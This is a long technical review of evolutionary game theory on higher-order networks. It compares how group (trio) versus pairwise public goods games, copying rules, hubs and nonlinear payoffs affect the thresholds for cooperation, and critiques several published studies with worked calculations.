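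Removing the returned share also tests this explanation. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* describes a group game in which a cooperator pays c once per group, gives b to each of the other members and keeps nothing. Cooperation is favoured when b/c exceeds the number of groups, whatever their size. For two filled triangles the critical ratio is therefore 2. Since a cooperator gives b to two players in each triangle, the total benefit given must exceed four times the cost, just as in four donation games. Trios therefore no longer have an advantage. The paper simulates both the donation game and the public goods game, for players with four links and players with two filled triangles. With two million runs per point, the fixation probabilities agree with the predictions.

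### Why the same thresholds lead to opposite conclusions

As a player joins more groups, its number of neighbours grows without limit, and so does the threshold for donation games, but Guo, Meng and Li's threshold for hyperedges, dg/(d + 1), never exceeds g. They infer that group interactions reduce the harm that additional neighbours do to cooperation.

But the threshold in two-player public goods games also has a ceiling, which is lower, at 2. A ceiling exists because contributors recover nearly all of their contribution when b/c is close to g. At the threshold, a contributor loses c/(d + 1) per group, which is a third of the contribution for a player in two groups and about 1 per cent for a player in 100. More neighbours still make cooperation harder, because they reduce the largest net loss at which selection favours contributing.

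Han and colleagues conclude that larger groups make cooperation harder, because their threshold rises with group size. With eight neighbours, it is about 1.78 for pairs, 2.4 for trios and 3.33 for groups of five. Dividing these thresholds by group size reverses the trend, giving 0.89, 0.80 and 0.67. The equivalent donation-game ratio is 8 in all three cases, so neither trend is evidence that group size affects cooperation when the number of neighbours is fixed.

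*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* also reports a stronger dilemma in larger groups, but it fixes the number of groups per player. Cooperation requires a ratio of 2.4 when each player belongs to four trios and 1.6 when each belongs to four pairs. The equivalent donation-game ratios are 8 and 4, so cooperation really is harder in trios in this comparison. This is because a player in four trios has eight neighbours instead of four.

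Using centred groups as the baseline creates a similar problem. Wang and colleagues calculated thresholds for four real hypergraphs, then linked everyone who shared a group and calculated the thresholds for centred groups on the resulting networks. The thresholds were much higher for the centred groups, and they concluded that higher-order interactions typically promote cooperation. But both sets of thresholds are for games played in groups, so comparing them cannot show that groups do better than pairs. The centred groups are also larger, because each contains all of its host's neighbours, and a larger group returns less of each contribution at the same b/c. This probably explains much of the gap. In the four-neighbour case, thresholds of 3.57 and 2 become 0.71 and 0.67 when divided by group size.

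### When contributing already pays

Wang and Su attribute the advantage of public goods games largely to the share that contributors get back, which they call self-reciprocity. They calculated thresholds for centred groups on all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. A high enough multiplication factor led selection to favour cooperation on every network except the fully connected ones. In donation games under death-birth updating, more than half of the networks had no usable threshold.

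These results make the public goods game look far more favourable to cooperation than it is. Wang and Su place thresholds of up to 30 in their most relaxed category, but no group in these networks has more than eight members. Once the multiplication factor exceeds 8, contributors always get back more than they put in, so there is no longer a dilemma. Wang and Su note that the dilemma may disappear when the factor exceeds the group size.

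Contributing can fail to spread even when it is profitable. On a fully connected network, everyone belongs to the same pools, so defectors receive the same shares as contributors and are always ahead by the amount they did not contribute. Players who copy the more successful will copy defectors, even if each defector would earn more by contributing. Wang and Su conclude that self-reciprocity works only when the network separates players into different groups, so that some of a contributor's rivals do not receive what the contributor receives.

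The conversion formula gives the same answer. In a single isolated group of g players, B is −(g − 1), so selection never favours giving up payoff to help others. The denominator g − 1 + B is then zero, so no value of b/c is high enough.

### Joining separate groups

Guo, Meng and Li also studied two ways to join isolated groups of this kind. In the first, a single individual belongs to all of the groups. In the second, one member from each group also joins the others in an additional group, which is a hyperedge linking the original groups.

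With original groups of ten, the additional hyperedge gives the lower threshold when there are at most about ten groups, and the shared individual gives the lower threshold when there are more. With groups of 1,000, the two thresholds are almost equal. With groups of two, the hyperedge always gives the lower threshold. Guo, Meng and Li find this surprising because earlier work had associated large groups with less cooperation, and they suggest that hyperedges could help cooperation emerge in large populations.

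The groups play public goods games in both designs, so the choice of a donation-game baseline does not affect this result. But the result concerns where to place a connection and does not compare joint games with pairwise ones. The advantage for groups of two is also partly due to a weak alternative. When one individual belongs to every pair, the network is a star with that individual at the hub, and the outer players compete only when the hub's place becomes vacant. An outer cooperator earns b/2 − c more than an outer defector, whatever the hub does. The critical ratio for the star is therefore exactly 2, the point at which contributing to a pair no longer lowers the contributor's own payoff.

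### How far the formulas reach

The thresholds of 4, 2 and 1.6 are for very large populations. For finite populations in which all positions are equivalent and no two groups share more than one member, Guo, Meng and Li give a critical ratio of

(N − 2)gd / (N(d + 1) − 2gd).

The thresholds for cooperation are higher in a small population than in a very large one. With 48 players and four neighbours each, the multiplication factor of the public goods game must exceed 2.09 instead of 2 when each player belongs to two filled triangles, and 1.64 instead of 1.6 when each plays four two-player games. In the donation game, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 4.6 instead of 4.

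The correction is much larger in small populations. Suppose nine players stand in a three-by-three grid, and each row and each column is a trio, so each player belongs to two trios and has four neighbours. The threshold ratio is 2.8 for the trios, about 1.93 for two-player public goods games on the same links, and 28 for donation games. A comparison with donation games would make trios look ten times better here, but only twice as good in a very large population. In both populations, the trio game at its threshold is equivalent to a donation game at the donation threshold.

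The simple rules also depend on groups sharing few members. In a large population, dg/(d + 1) is the highest possible critical ratio for hypergraphs with the same d and g, and overlap between groups lowers the ratio. Triangles of links similarly lower the ratio for centred groups. On a square lattice where everyone has eight neighbours, the rule of Li and colleagues gives 81/11, or about 7.36, whereas Wang and Su's calculation, which accounts for the triangles, gives about 5.79.

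All of these thresholds also require weak selection. With stronger selection, the chance that two neighbours share a strategy depends on their payoffs, so the calculation no longer holds. The equivalence between linear trios and suitably chosen pairwise games holds at any strength of selection, because the payoffs are the same.

The copying rule can change the thresholds even under weak selection. In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) recover the critical ratio dg/(d + 1) when players consult all their neighbours. They find that the ratio rises to g, the value at which the dilemma ends, when players consult several members of only one group.

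## Random groups, hubs and copying rules in the linear game

In some simulations of the linear public goods game, playing in groups barely helps cooperators, while in others it helps them considerably. Two studies with these opposite results both measure the threshold as R/g, the share of a contribution that returns to the contributor, so the dilemma ends when R/g reaches 1.

### Groups placed at random

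In *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2021) put 1,000 players into randomly chosen groups of equal size, and repeated this for sizes two to five. At each update, a random player picks one of its groups. All members of that group play in every group they belong to, and each receives its average payoff per game. The player then copies the member with the highest payoff, with a probability equal to the gap between their payoffs divided by the largest gap the game allows.

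Cooperation appears when R/g is close to 1, whatever the group size. The threshold is slightly below 1 when there are just enough groups to connect the population, and approaches 1 as the number of groups grows. In a well-mixed population the threshold is exactly 1, because cooperators and defectors meet the same number of cooperators on average, so their payoffs differ only by a cooperator's net loss from contributing, 1 − R/g.

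Random placement alone does not explain this result. In the sparsest hypergraphs each player belongs to about seven groups, and under death-birth updating the rule dg/(d + 1) would put the threshold for R/g at 7/8. The copying rule matters too, because players compare themselves only with members of a group they share. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are in the same group. The cooperator's contribution to that group returns b/g to both of them, so only its contributions to the other d − 1 groups give it an advantage. It also has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour in those other groups. Under weak selection its payoff therefore exceeds the defector's by

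(d − 1)b/g + b/g − dc = d(b/g − c),

which is positive only if b/c exceeds g. This is why Lin and colleagues find a threshold of g when players consult a single group. The players of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues are under stronger selection, so the sum is only a guide to their behaviour, but it gives nearly the right threshold. Letting players consider a random member of the group instead of the best-paid one leaves the threshold unchanged and slows the population down.

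In the sparsest hypergraphs, the threshold for R/g falls as groups get larger, and the paper concludes that large groups are better at fostering cooperation there. But the comparison fixes the number of groups per player, so the number of neighbours rises from about seven in pairs to 14 in trios and 28 in groups of five. The conclusion also depends on dividing by g, because the threshold for the multiplication factor R itself rises from close to 2 in pairs to close to 3 in trios.

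Group size has a clearer effect on speed. Starting from half cooperators, a population of N players comes within one player of a uniform state after about

ln(N − 1) × Δ / |1 − R/g|

time steps, where Δ is the largest possible payoff gap. When R/g is 0.8, cooperation disappears after about 35 steps in pairs, 62 in trios and 117 in groups of five. When R/g is 1.2, it takes over after about 48, 90 and 173 steps. But the average difference between cooperators and defectors is the same in all these groups. Larger groups are slower because the copying rule divides by Δ, which grows with group size. Under a Fermi rule with a fixed K, most of this slowdown should vanish.

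Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) describe their random hypergraphs as a null model, a baseline to which researchers can add other features. Their main finding is that random groups give much the same results as no structure. Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, use the same hypergraphs and copying rule, but cite the 2021 study as showing that higher-order interactions can significantly enhance the stability of cooperation.

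### Hubs and groups of different sizes

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues then let some players belong to many more groups than others. In one family of hypergraphs, these hubs share groups with a representative sample of the population, and the threshold stays where it was. A second family has the most extreme hubs, and the number of groups a player belongs to is correlated with the number its fellow group members belong to. Here the threshold moves even closer to 1, so the hubs make cooperation harder. Their explanation is that pockets of cooperators can survive below the threshold in parts of the hypergraph with few connections to the rest, and hubs connect these parts to defectors elsewhere.

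Because groups differ in size, the study assumes a multiplication factor of R = αg^β for a group of size g. If β is 0, every group has the same factor, and if β is 1, every group returns the same share to its contributors. The threshold is the value of α at which R/g, averaged over all the groups a player belongs to, equals 1.

| How R depends on group size | Threshold for α, pairs only | Half pairs, half trios | Trios only |
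|---|---|---|---|
| R = α | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| R = αg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R = αg² | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

Replacing pairs with trios therefore makes cooperation harder in the first row, has no effect in the second and makes it easier in the third. In the mixed population of the first row, contributors at the threshold recover 120 per cent of their contribution in pairs and 80 per cent in trios, so the pairs support cooperation in the trios. In the third row, the trios support cooperation in the pairs. The simulations cover 35 mixtures of group sizes from two to five and agree well with the formula.

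The study also tries to estimate how the return actually depends on group size from 577,886 physics papers, treating each paper as a group of authors. The estimated return, R/g, is highest for teams of three in *Physical Review Letters* and teams of five in *Physical Review Applied*. But the method assumes that authors belong to groups of each size in proportion to the return those groups offer. The size with the most memberships therefore always gets the highest estimated return, so the estimates are not independent evidence that teams of three work best.

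### Why hubs helped cooperation in another study

Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, conclude that group interactions promote cooperation. They start with a clustered network of 500 players and turn a share p of its triangles into three-player games, removing the two-player games along the sides of those triangles. All games are pairwise when p is 0 and have three players when p is 1. They use two networks, the triangle-grown network of Dorogovtsev and Mendes and the Holme–Kim network, both of which combine hubs with many triangles.

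| | Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues | Burgio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of trios | random | triangles of a clustered network with hubs |
| Same for pairs and trios | groups per player (sparsest case) | neighbours per player |
| Payoff | average per game | sum over all games |
| Player considered for copying | best-paid member of one group | random neighbour |
| Threshold for R/g in trios | close to 1 | about 0.6 |

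At K = 1, as p rises from 0 to 1, the threshold for R/g falls from 0.75 to 0.58 on the triangle-grown network and from 0.78 to 0.60 on the Holme–Kim network. It falls similarly under weaker selection. On networks with randomly placed links, which have few triangles and no large hubs, the threshold is just below 1. This agrees with the other study's result for random hypergraphs, which have a similar structure.

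Hubs probably have opposite effects in the two studies because one sums payoffs and the other averages them. Suppose a cooperating hub is in 30 groups, its defecting neighbours are in ten each, and half of everyone's partners cooperate. If players receive their average payoff, the hub does worse than its neighbours whenever R/g is below 1. If they receive the sum, the hub benefits from cooperating partners in three times as many groups, which can outweigh what it loses by contributing. It then does better than its neighbours once R/g exceeds 0.75 in pairs or 0.60 in trios. Burgio and colleagues explain their thresholds with this kind of calculation, which predicts 0.71 to 0.79 in pairs and 0.55 to 0.65 in trios for the hubs in their networks. Removing most of the clustering raised the pairwise thresholds only slightly, to 0.79 and 0.80, which also suggests that hubs matter most.

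The calculation explains why cooperation survives below R/g = 1, but it doesn't show that hubs help more in trios. Both of the hub's thresholds, 0.75 in pairs and 0.60 in trios, correspond to a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. The same conversion can be applied to the simulated thresholds:

| Network and games | R/g | R | Equivalent donation-game ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle-grown, pairs | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
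| Triangle-grown, trios | 0.58 | 1.74 | 2.8 |
| Holme–Kim, pairs | 0.78 | 1.56 | 3.5 |
| Holme–Kim, trios | 0.60 | 1.80 | 3.0 |

Trios look much better than pairs when compared by R/g, worse when compared by R, and moderately better when the payoffs are made equivalent. The remaining advantage probably comes from overlapping triangles. On the triangle-grown network, a hub with 20 neighbours is in 19 triangles. Each three-player game is equivalent to two donation games for each player, so filling the triangles raises the hub's number of donation games from 20 to 38. A player with two neighbours is in one triangle and has two donation games either way. Filling triangles therefore gives hubs a larger share of all play. Pairwise donation games would have the same effect if each linked pair played once for every triangle containing their link.

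Defecting hubs also benefit. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns more as R rises, and if it has enough neighbours, its lead over them grows too. When the cooperators on the triangle-grown network have eight neighbours each, the defector needs at least 16 neighbours for its lead to grow in pairs, but only 11 in trios. Burgio and colleagues think this partly explains why the transition from defection to cooperation becomes more gradual as they fill more triangles.

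### Five ways to copy through groups

In these simulations groups matter mainly for payoffs, but they can also affect whom people learn from. Ana might notice that one of her groups is doing well and copy someone in it, without knowing what any individual member earns. Wang and colleagues compare five copying rules that each begin with a random player choosing one of its groups and then a member of that group.

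| Rule | Choice of group | Choice of member |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order death-birth | favours groups whose other members earn more | favours members who earn more |
| Higher-order imitation | the same, counting the player's own payoff | the same, but the player may choose itself |
| Higher-order pair comparison | ignores payoffs | random, followed by a comparison with the player's own payoff |
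| Group inner comparison | ignores payoffs | favours members who earn more, and the player may choose itself |
| Group mutual comparison | favours groups that earn more | random |

Splitting each member's payoff into its group's average and its own difference from that average shows why the rules differ. Defectors do well on the difference because they receive the same share of the group's pool as cooperators without contributing. Cooperators do well on the group average because each contribution raises everyone's payoff in the group.

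Group inner comparison uses only the distance from the average. The player's possible models all share a group, so a cooperator's advantage over a defector is again d(b/g − c) and the threshold is g. Pair comparison has the same threshold because the player and its model also share a group. In a finite population the thresholds are slightly higher than g, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner and so has slightly fewer cooperators to meet than a defector. If all groups have the same size, these two rules favour cooperation only when the game is no longer a dilemma.

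Death-birth updating chooses directly among all neighbours by payoff. Under weak selection, this is equivalent to choosing a group by payoff and then a member of that group by payoff, so the threshold is dg/(d + 1) when groups barely overlap.

Group mutual comparison uses only the group average, so a defector gains nothing from earning more than the cooperators in its own group. Suppose one of the player's groups contains one more cooperator than another. That cooperator gives b/g to each of the g − 1 members other than the player, including itself. From its remaining groups it gets back (d − 1)b/g, plus b/g from its one extra cooperating neighbour, and it pays dc in total. The group's combined payoff is higher if

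(g − 1)b/g + db/g > dc, or b/c > dg/(d + g − 1).

The player's own payoff counts equally in all its groups, so it does not affect the choice. For players with four neighbours in a large population, the thresholds are:

| Copying rule | Two filled triangles | Four two-player public goods games |
|---|---|---|
| Group mutual comparison | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Higher-order death-birth | 2 | 1.6 |
| Group inner comparison or pair comparison | 3 | 2 |

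Under group mutual comparison, cooperation needs a lower multiplication factor in trios than in pairs, even when the factor is not divided by group size. The difference is larger at equal payoffs. When the games are expressed as donation games, the required benefit-to-cost ratio equals the number of groups each player belongs to, which is 2 for the trios and 4 for the pairs. Under death-birth updating, the ratio is 4 for both.

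This is an advantage for trios with the same neighbours and equivalent payoffs, but it comes from the copying rule rather than the joint game. If Ana, Ben and Cleo played three donation games and still chose whom to copy by first comparing the success of their trios, the threshold would fall in the same way.

### The rules on real hypergraphs

Wang and colleagues calculate the thresholds for two sets of scientific papers, in which the groups are co-authors, and two online forums, in which the groups are people who took part in the same thread. Their values of R are:

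| | DBLP co-authors | MAG co-authors | Mathematics forum | Ubuntu forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean group size | 4.46 | 5.38 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Group mutual comparison | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| Higher-order death-birth | 2.63 | 3.15 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| Higher-order imitation | 3.10 | 3.63 | 1.82 | 1.79 |
| Pair comparison and inner comparison | 4.56 | 5.53 | 2.10 | 2.09 |

In simulations at these thresholds, a single cooperator's chance of taking over was within 2 per cent of 1/N. The simple formula for group mutual comparison also comes close, giving 1.23 and 1.21 for the co-authors and 1.38 and 1.34 for the forums. Under pair comparison and inner comparison, the factor must exceed the mean group size in all four cases, although a dilemma remains in any group larger than the factor.

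Group mutual comparison has a large advantage over death-birth among the co-authors and almost none in the forums, where nearly all groups are pairs. In a pair there is only one other person to copy, so choosing the group already determines who is copied.

The forums also weaken the paper's comparison of these hypergraphs with public goods games centred on each player, which have higher thresholds in all four data sets. The mathematics forum has 131 groups with an average of 2.008 members. If every thread has at least two participants, 130 of these groups are pairs and one is a trio. The "higher-order" model of this forum is therefore almost entirely pairwise, and the centred games have the larger groups.

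*Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* tests copying better because it compares copying through groups with copying between pairs. Copying through groups generally favours cooperation more in most of the networks studied. The paper calls the mutual rule "open-minded" and the inner rule "myopic", the latter because a player using it never compares its groups.

### When players can change how they copy

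These results all assume that everyone uses the same copying rule. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lets players copy both another player's strategy and that player's rule for choosing whom to copy. The three competing rules base this choice on group success, individual success within a group, or both. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy and rule, so the population never settles permanently. The study counts cooperation as favoured when cooperators make up more than half of the population on average.

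When only one rule is used at a time, choosing by group success has the lowest threshold for R/g in all 24 real populations studied. In the five political populations, the average threshold is 0.103 for group success, 0.846 for both kinds of success and 1.207 for individual success. When the rules compete, cooperators tend to adopt the group rule, which in turn helps cooperation. This feedback can be modest. Among historians linked by co-authorship, cooperators with the group rule made up 15.1 per cent of the population, against 12.8 and 12.7 per cent for cooperators with the other two rules. In total, cooperators made up about 41 per cent of the population.

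Players can also do better without comparing whole groups if they look for models in several of them. Lin and colleagues measure this by the chance that two people a player consults come from different groups, which they call information diversity. For a player in four trios, their formula gives:

| Whom the player consults | Information diversity | Threshold for R |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners in one trio | 0 | 3 |
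| Both partners in two trios | 2/3 | 2.5 |
| Both partners in all four trios | 6/7 | 2.4 |
| One partner in each of two or more trios | 1 | 2.33 |

Consulting two partners from different trios is therefore better for cooperation than consulting all eight partners. Two partners from the same trio share a pool, where the defector gets as much from the cooperator's contribution as the cooperator does. Group mutual comparison still has a lower threshold for this player, at 2.

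### Conformity within a group

A group can also influence a player through agreement among its members, regardless of what they earn. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* studies a copying rule in which n group members with the same strategy have a combined weight of n^(1 + λθ), where θ is the strength of selection and λ measures conformity. If Ben and Cleo disagree, each has a weight of 1 whatever λ is. If they agree, a positive λ gives them a combined weight of more than 2, so they influence Ana more than two members counted separately would. A negative λ has the opposite effect, which the paper calls novelty-seeking. In a pair there is only one other member, so λ has no effect.

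Conformity makes it harder for a rare strategy to spread, because a single cooperator cannot form a unanimous pair. This effect is three times as strong when everyone belongs to very many trios as when everyone belongs to two. When payoffs also matter, conformity raises the critical ratio in both the donation game and the public goods game, and novelty-seeking lowers it.

The paper therefore concludes that conformity hinders cooperation, but this conclusion depends on comparing a cooperator's fixation probability with 1/N. Conformity reduces the fixation probability of a single defector among cooperators by the same amount. If the cooperator's fixation probability is compared with the defector's instead, the two effects cancel under weak selection, and conformity leaves the critical ratio unchanged.

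## Nonlinear three-player dilemmas and the sudden onset of cooperation

With linear payoffs, the differences between pairs and trios came from who a player's neighbours were, how researchers counted games and whom players copied. Civilini and colleagues changed the payoffs. In their model, a population that would end in full defection playing only in pairs can sustain a majority of cooperators once enough of its games have three players. This majority appears suddenly as the share of three-player games increases.

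### The model and its two sets of payoffs

The players form a random hypergraph of pairs and trios. Each player takes part in 20 games on average, and a share φ of these are three-player games. Raising φ keeps the number of games the same but gives players more neighbours, from about 20 when all games are pairwise to about 40 when all are three-player. Each player compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour under the Fermi rule. K is 20, which for a player with 20 games is like averaging payoffs and setting K to 1.

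Both kinds of game have the same T and S, and the three-player game adds G and W, which apply when the other two players make different choices.

The study exists in two versions with different payoffs. The 2023 preprint simulates 1,000 players with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, and G − W is 2.5 in its main example. The version published in 2024 simulates 1,500 players with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, and G − W is 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The pairwise game is a donation game in both. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 in the preprint and 0.1 in the published version, whatever the other player does. The benefit-to-cost ratios are therefore 3 and 11, so the dilemma is much milder in the published version.

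### Why cooperation appears suddenly

In a well-mixed population where a fraction x cooperates, trios change the average gain from cooperating only through cases in which a player's two partners make different choices. This happens with probability 2x(1 − x), and the player then gains G − W by cooperating. If the gain were linear, it would be halfway between the gains in the other two cases, at (1 − T + S)/2. Q, the measure of departure from a linear gain introduced earlier, is twice the difference between these two amounts. If a share φ of games are trios, they therefore add φQx(1 − x) to the pairwise gain of x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S. Collecting the powers of x gives the form in the paper,

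−Qφx² + (Qφ − u − 2S)x + S,

with u = T − S − 1 and Q = 2(G − W) + u.

With the published payoffs and G − W = 0.5, u is 0.2 and Q is 1.2, so the gain is 1.2φx(1 − x) − 0.1. Trios help most when half the population cooperates, because x(1 − x) then reaches its maximum of 1/4, and the gain is 0.3φ − 0.1. If φ is below 1/3, the gain is negative at every x, and cooperation dies out.

Above φ = 1/3, cooperators do better than defectors when x is within a band around 1/2. At φ = 0.5 the band runs from about 0.21 to 0.79. The lower limit is the critical mass. Cooperators disappear if their share starts below it, and if it starts above, it settles at 0.79. The onset of cooperation is sudden because the band first appears at x = 1/2, so the stable share of cooperators starts at 50 per cent. Full cooperation is never stable here, because a lone defector among cooperators gains 0.1.

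In the preprint's example, Q is 6 and the gain is 6φx(1 − x) − 0.5. This is exactly five times the published gain and is zero at the same points, so the critical share of 1/3 and the limits of 0.21 and 0.79 hold for both versions. For other prisoner's dilemmas with positive Q, the critical share is

φ = (u + 2√(−S(T − 1))) / Q,

provided that the result is no greater than 1.

### What the simulations found

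Chance eventually makes any finite population uniform. Civilini and colleagues therefore measured how often each share of cooperators occurred while both strategies were still present, and treated the peaks of this distribution as the stable states. They repeated the simulations for populations of 300 to 1,500 players and extrapolated to an infinite one. The critical share was 0.334 ± 0.005, compared with a predicted 1/3. The stable shares also matched the prediction.

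The preprint estimated the critical mass from the share of the distribution below the dip between its two peaks. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, measured it directly. They started populations of 500 to 50,000 players with chosen shares of cooperators on new random hypergraphs, using the published payoffs, and counted how often cooperation became established. At φ = 0.5, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 around the predicted initial share of 0.21. The rise is gradual in small populations. By their formula, cooperation becomes established among 1,000 players about 82 per cent of the time if 26 per cent cooperate at the start, and about 17 per cent of the time if 16 per cent do.

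The simulations closely match the equation, which assumes that everyone meets everyone, so the random hypergraph adds little and the jump must come from the payoffs. Selection is fairly weak in these simulations, which probably helps the equation fit, but Civilini and colleagues report consistent results when they vary the strength of selection by a factor of at least 100 and when they use death-birth updating.

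Regular lattices behave differently. Cooperation can still survive there when φ is high enough, but Civilini and colleagues found no bistability.

### A different game or a third player?

Civilini and colleagues call a three-player game a prisoner's dilemma if T exceeds 1 and S is negative, the same condition as in the two-player game. This condition leaves out G and W, which determine whether cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting when exactly one of the other two players cooperates.

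The additive extension of the published pairwise game has G = 0.45 and W = 0.55. A player next to one cooperator and one defector loses 0.1 by cooperating, just as in a pair. In the simulated games, the same player gains at least 0.5 by cooperating, so defecting is not always the better choice. Two cooperators and one defector can therefore be in equilibrium even in a single round, since none of the three would gain by switching. In the additive version, the only single-round equilibrium is for all three to defect.

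The effect of this change shows up when T = 1.1 and S = −0.1 stay fixed and only G − W varies:

| G − W | Q | Critical share of trios | Critical mass at φ = 0.5 | Stable share at φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (additive) | 0 | none | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Cooperation cannot survive in a well-mixed population if G − W is below 0.1, even if every game has three players. For other prisoner's dilemmas, this limit is √(−S(T − 1)). Adding a third player can therefore sustain cooperation only if the incentives also change.

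In the last row, G = 1 and W = 0. This describes Ana, Ben and Cleo's garden if it gives each of them 1.1 when at least two of them work and nothing otherwise, and working costs 0.1. Only the second worker increases what the garden gives. Q is twice the gain from being the second cooperator minus the gains from being the first and the third, so it is positive here and negative in the earlier all-or-nothing garden, where only the third worker increases what the garden gives. Compared with pairs that have the same T and S, trios help cooperators in this garden and hurt them in the earlier one.

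In a well-mixed population, full defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors can both be stable if the population plays a nonlinear three-player game. This is impossible if it plays only in pairs, because the gain in a two-player game is linear in x.

The preprint's payoffs are harder to defend. If W is not negative, G − W = 2.5 requires G to be at least 2.5. At G = 2.5, two cooperators and a defector would earn 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, or 6.5 in total, more than twice the 3 that three cooperators would earn. Setting G to 1 avoids this but makes W equal to −1.5. Each of the two defectors then loses 1.5 when the third player cooperates, and everyone would be better off if nobody cooperated.

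The published version rules out both possibilities by keeping G and W between 0 and 1, which limits G − W to 1. The critical share can still be 1/3 because the loss from cooperating is also smaller, at a fifth of its value in the preprint. With the preprint's T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, even the most favourable G and W within these limits would give a critical share of 2/3. So the sudden onset doesn't depend on the preprint's strange payoffs, but it needs many more trios when the temptation to defect is strong.

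### Does a sudden onset require three-player games?

Civilini and colleagues call their result "a novel explanation for the survival of cooperation". Pérez-Reche calls the transition non-diagnostic because a sudden onset with two stable states is "generic to cooperative nonlinear dynamics". A simpler model can match a qualitative feature like this more easily than the full dynamics, so a match is weak evidence for a particular mechanism. The two-player stag hunt, for example, already has two stable outcomes and a critical mass.

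Games can also become bistable because their payoffs change during play. *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* models this with a mix of pairs and trios. For some differences between the games' payoffs, both cooperation and defection are stable at every share of trios, including zero. Where a critical share exists, it is lower when the three-player dilemma is weaker. In the bistable cases, more trios still help by reducing the range of starting states that lead to defection.

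Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Is higher-order physics different?*, extend the objection to models of magnets, contagion, opinions and oscillators. These models can show jumps and bistability with group interactions, but also with pairwise interactions if they include thresholds, memory or other nonlinear effects. They conclude that jumps and bistability cannot be the distinguishing feature of group size.

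They then tested this on the cooperation model itself. In *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, Villegas and Meloni build a process in which no event involves more than two participants, but encounters leave short-lived records. For the published payoffs with G − W = 0.5, it works as follows:

- When a cooperator and a defector meet, one copies the other, with a slight bias towards defection.
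- Two cooperators who meet can leave a favourable record, and a defector who comes across it may start cooperating.
- A defector who comes across a favourable record can also leave an unfavourable one, and a cooperator who comes across that may start defecting.
- Both kinds of record fade.

Two cooperators meet with a frequency proportional to x², so favourable records settle at a density of x². Unfavourable records settle at x²(1 − x). Recruitment by favourable records and losses from unfavourable ones give the equation for cooperation the same x and x² terms as the three-player game. At φ = 0.5, with suitable rates, cooperation grows in proportion to x(1 − x)(0.6x − 0.6x² − 0.1), where the last factor equals the average gain from the game. Other payoffs may need a third kind of record, left by mixed pairs.

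In simulations with 20,000 individuals, this process had the same sudden onset, stable shares and critical mass as the game on random hypergraphs. The match in critical mass is more telling than the similar jump, which many unrelated systems also have, because the critical mass depends on the detailed payoffs.

The experiment shows that cooperation can begin suddenly without any three-way event, but not that ordinary two-player games would have the same effect. The individuals in this process don't earn payoffs, and Villegas and Meloni chose its rates to match the three-player game. An unfavourable record also combines information from three individuals, because it forms when a defector finds a trace left by two cooperators. In terms of Pérez-Reche's three questions, the pairwise model may use extra variables and has to reproduce the stable states and the critical mass. A two-player game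 with the same copying rule and no memory would fail to reproduce them in a well-mixed population.

The best reply comes from Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026), in *When higher-order interactions matter*. Battiston also co-wrote the Civilini study. They concede that an abrupt transition should not by itself count as evidence for a particular higher-order representation, but they argue that removing groups from a model may only move the complexity into its rules. For example, some models of opinion in groups have an exact pairwise version, but its link weights must change whenever opinions within the original groups change. Calculating those weights still requires knowing the groups.

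Arenas and colleagues also argue that whether two models are equivalent depends on what they have to reproduce. A pairwise model of an epidemic with a constant, rescaled infection rate can match the final level of infection in a group model but not how infection rises. Similarly, the memory model's stationary states match the game's however long the records last, but its path towards them matches only when records fade quickly. If unfavourable records last a very long time, the cooperative state can become unstable.

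The mechanism would therefore matter to someone trying to change behaviour. If the garden needs two people working at the same time, having Ben and Cleo work on different days would destroy the benefit, whereas in a model with memory Ana might still respond to both of them. Villegas and Meloni propose interventions that separate simultaneous exposure from accumulated memory, because the two can't be told apart by the size of the jump.

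### Other mixtures of pairs and trios

Civilini and colleagues choose payoffs in which the second cooperator matters most. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, instead let each further cooperator add ω times as much to the pool as the one before. Returns diminish if ω is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. Pairs and trios can have different values, ω₂ and ω₃. Measured in units of the cost, the average gains in a well-mixed population are

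(r/2)(1 + (ω₂ − 1)x) − 1 in pairs, and

(r/3)(1 + (ω₃ − 1)x)² − 1 in trios,

where r is the benefit-to-cost ratio for the first cooperator.

A few cooperators can spread among defectors only if r exceeds 6/(3 − φ). This threshold rises from 2 when all games are pairwise (φ = 0) to 3 when all are trios (φ = 1), because a trio divides the first cooperator's contribution among more people. The comparison uses the same r in both games, so the loss from cooperating differs between them.

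Cooperation rises gradually with r if returns diminish in both pairs and trios, and jumps if they increase in both. In either case, mixing the two group sizes only moves the thresholds. When returns diminish in one size and increase in the other, partial and full cooperation can both be stable, which is a new outcome. For example, with r = 2.3, a quarter of the games in trios, ω₂ = 0.2 and ω₃ = 2.1, the formulas above imply that the population settles at about 26 per cent cooperators if it starts below about 90 per cent, and reaches full cooperation if it starts higher.

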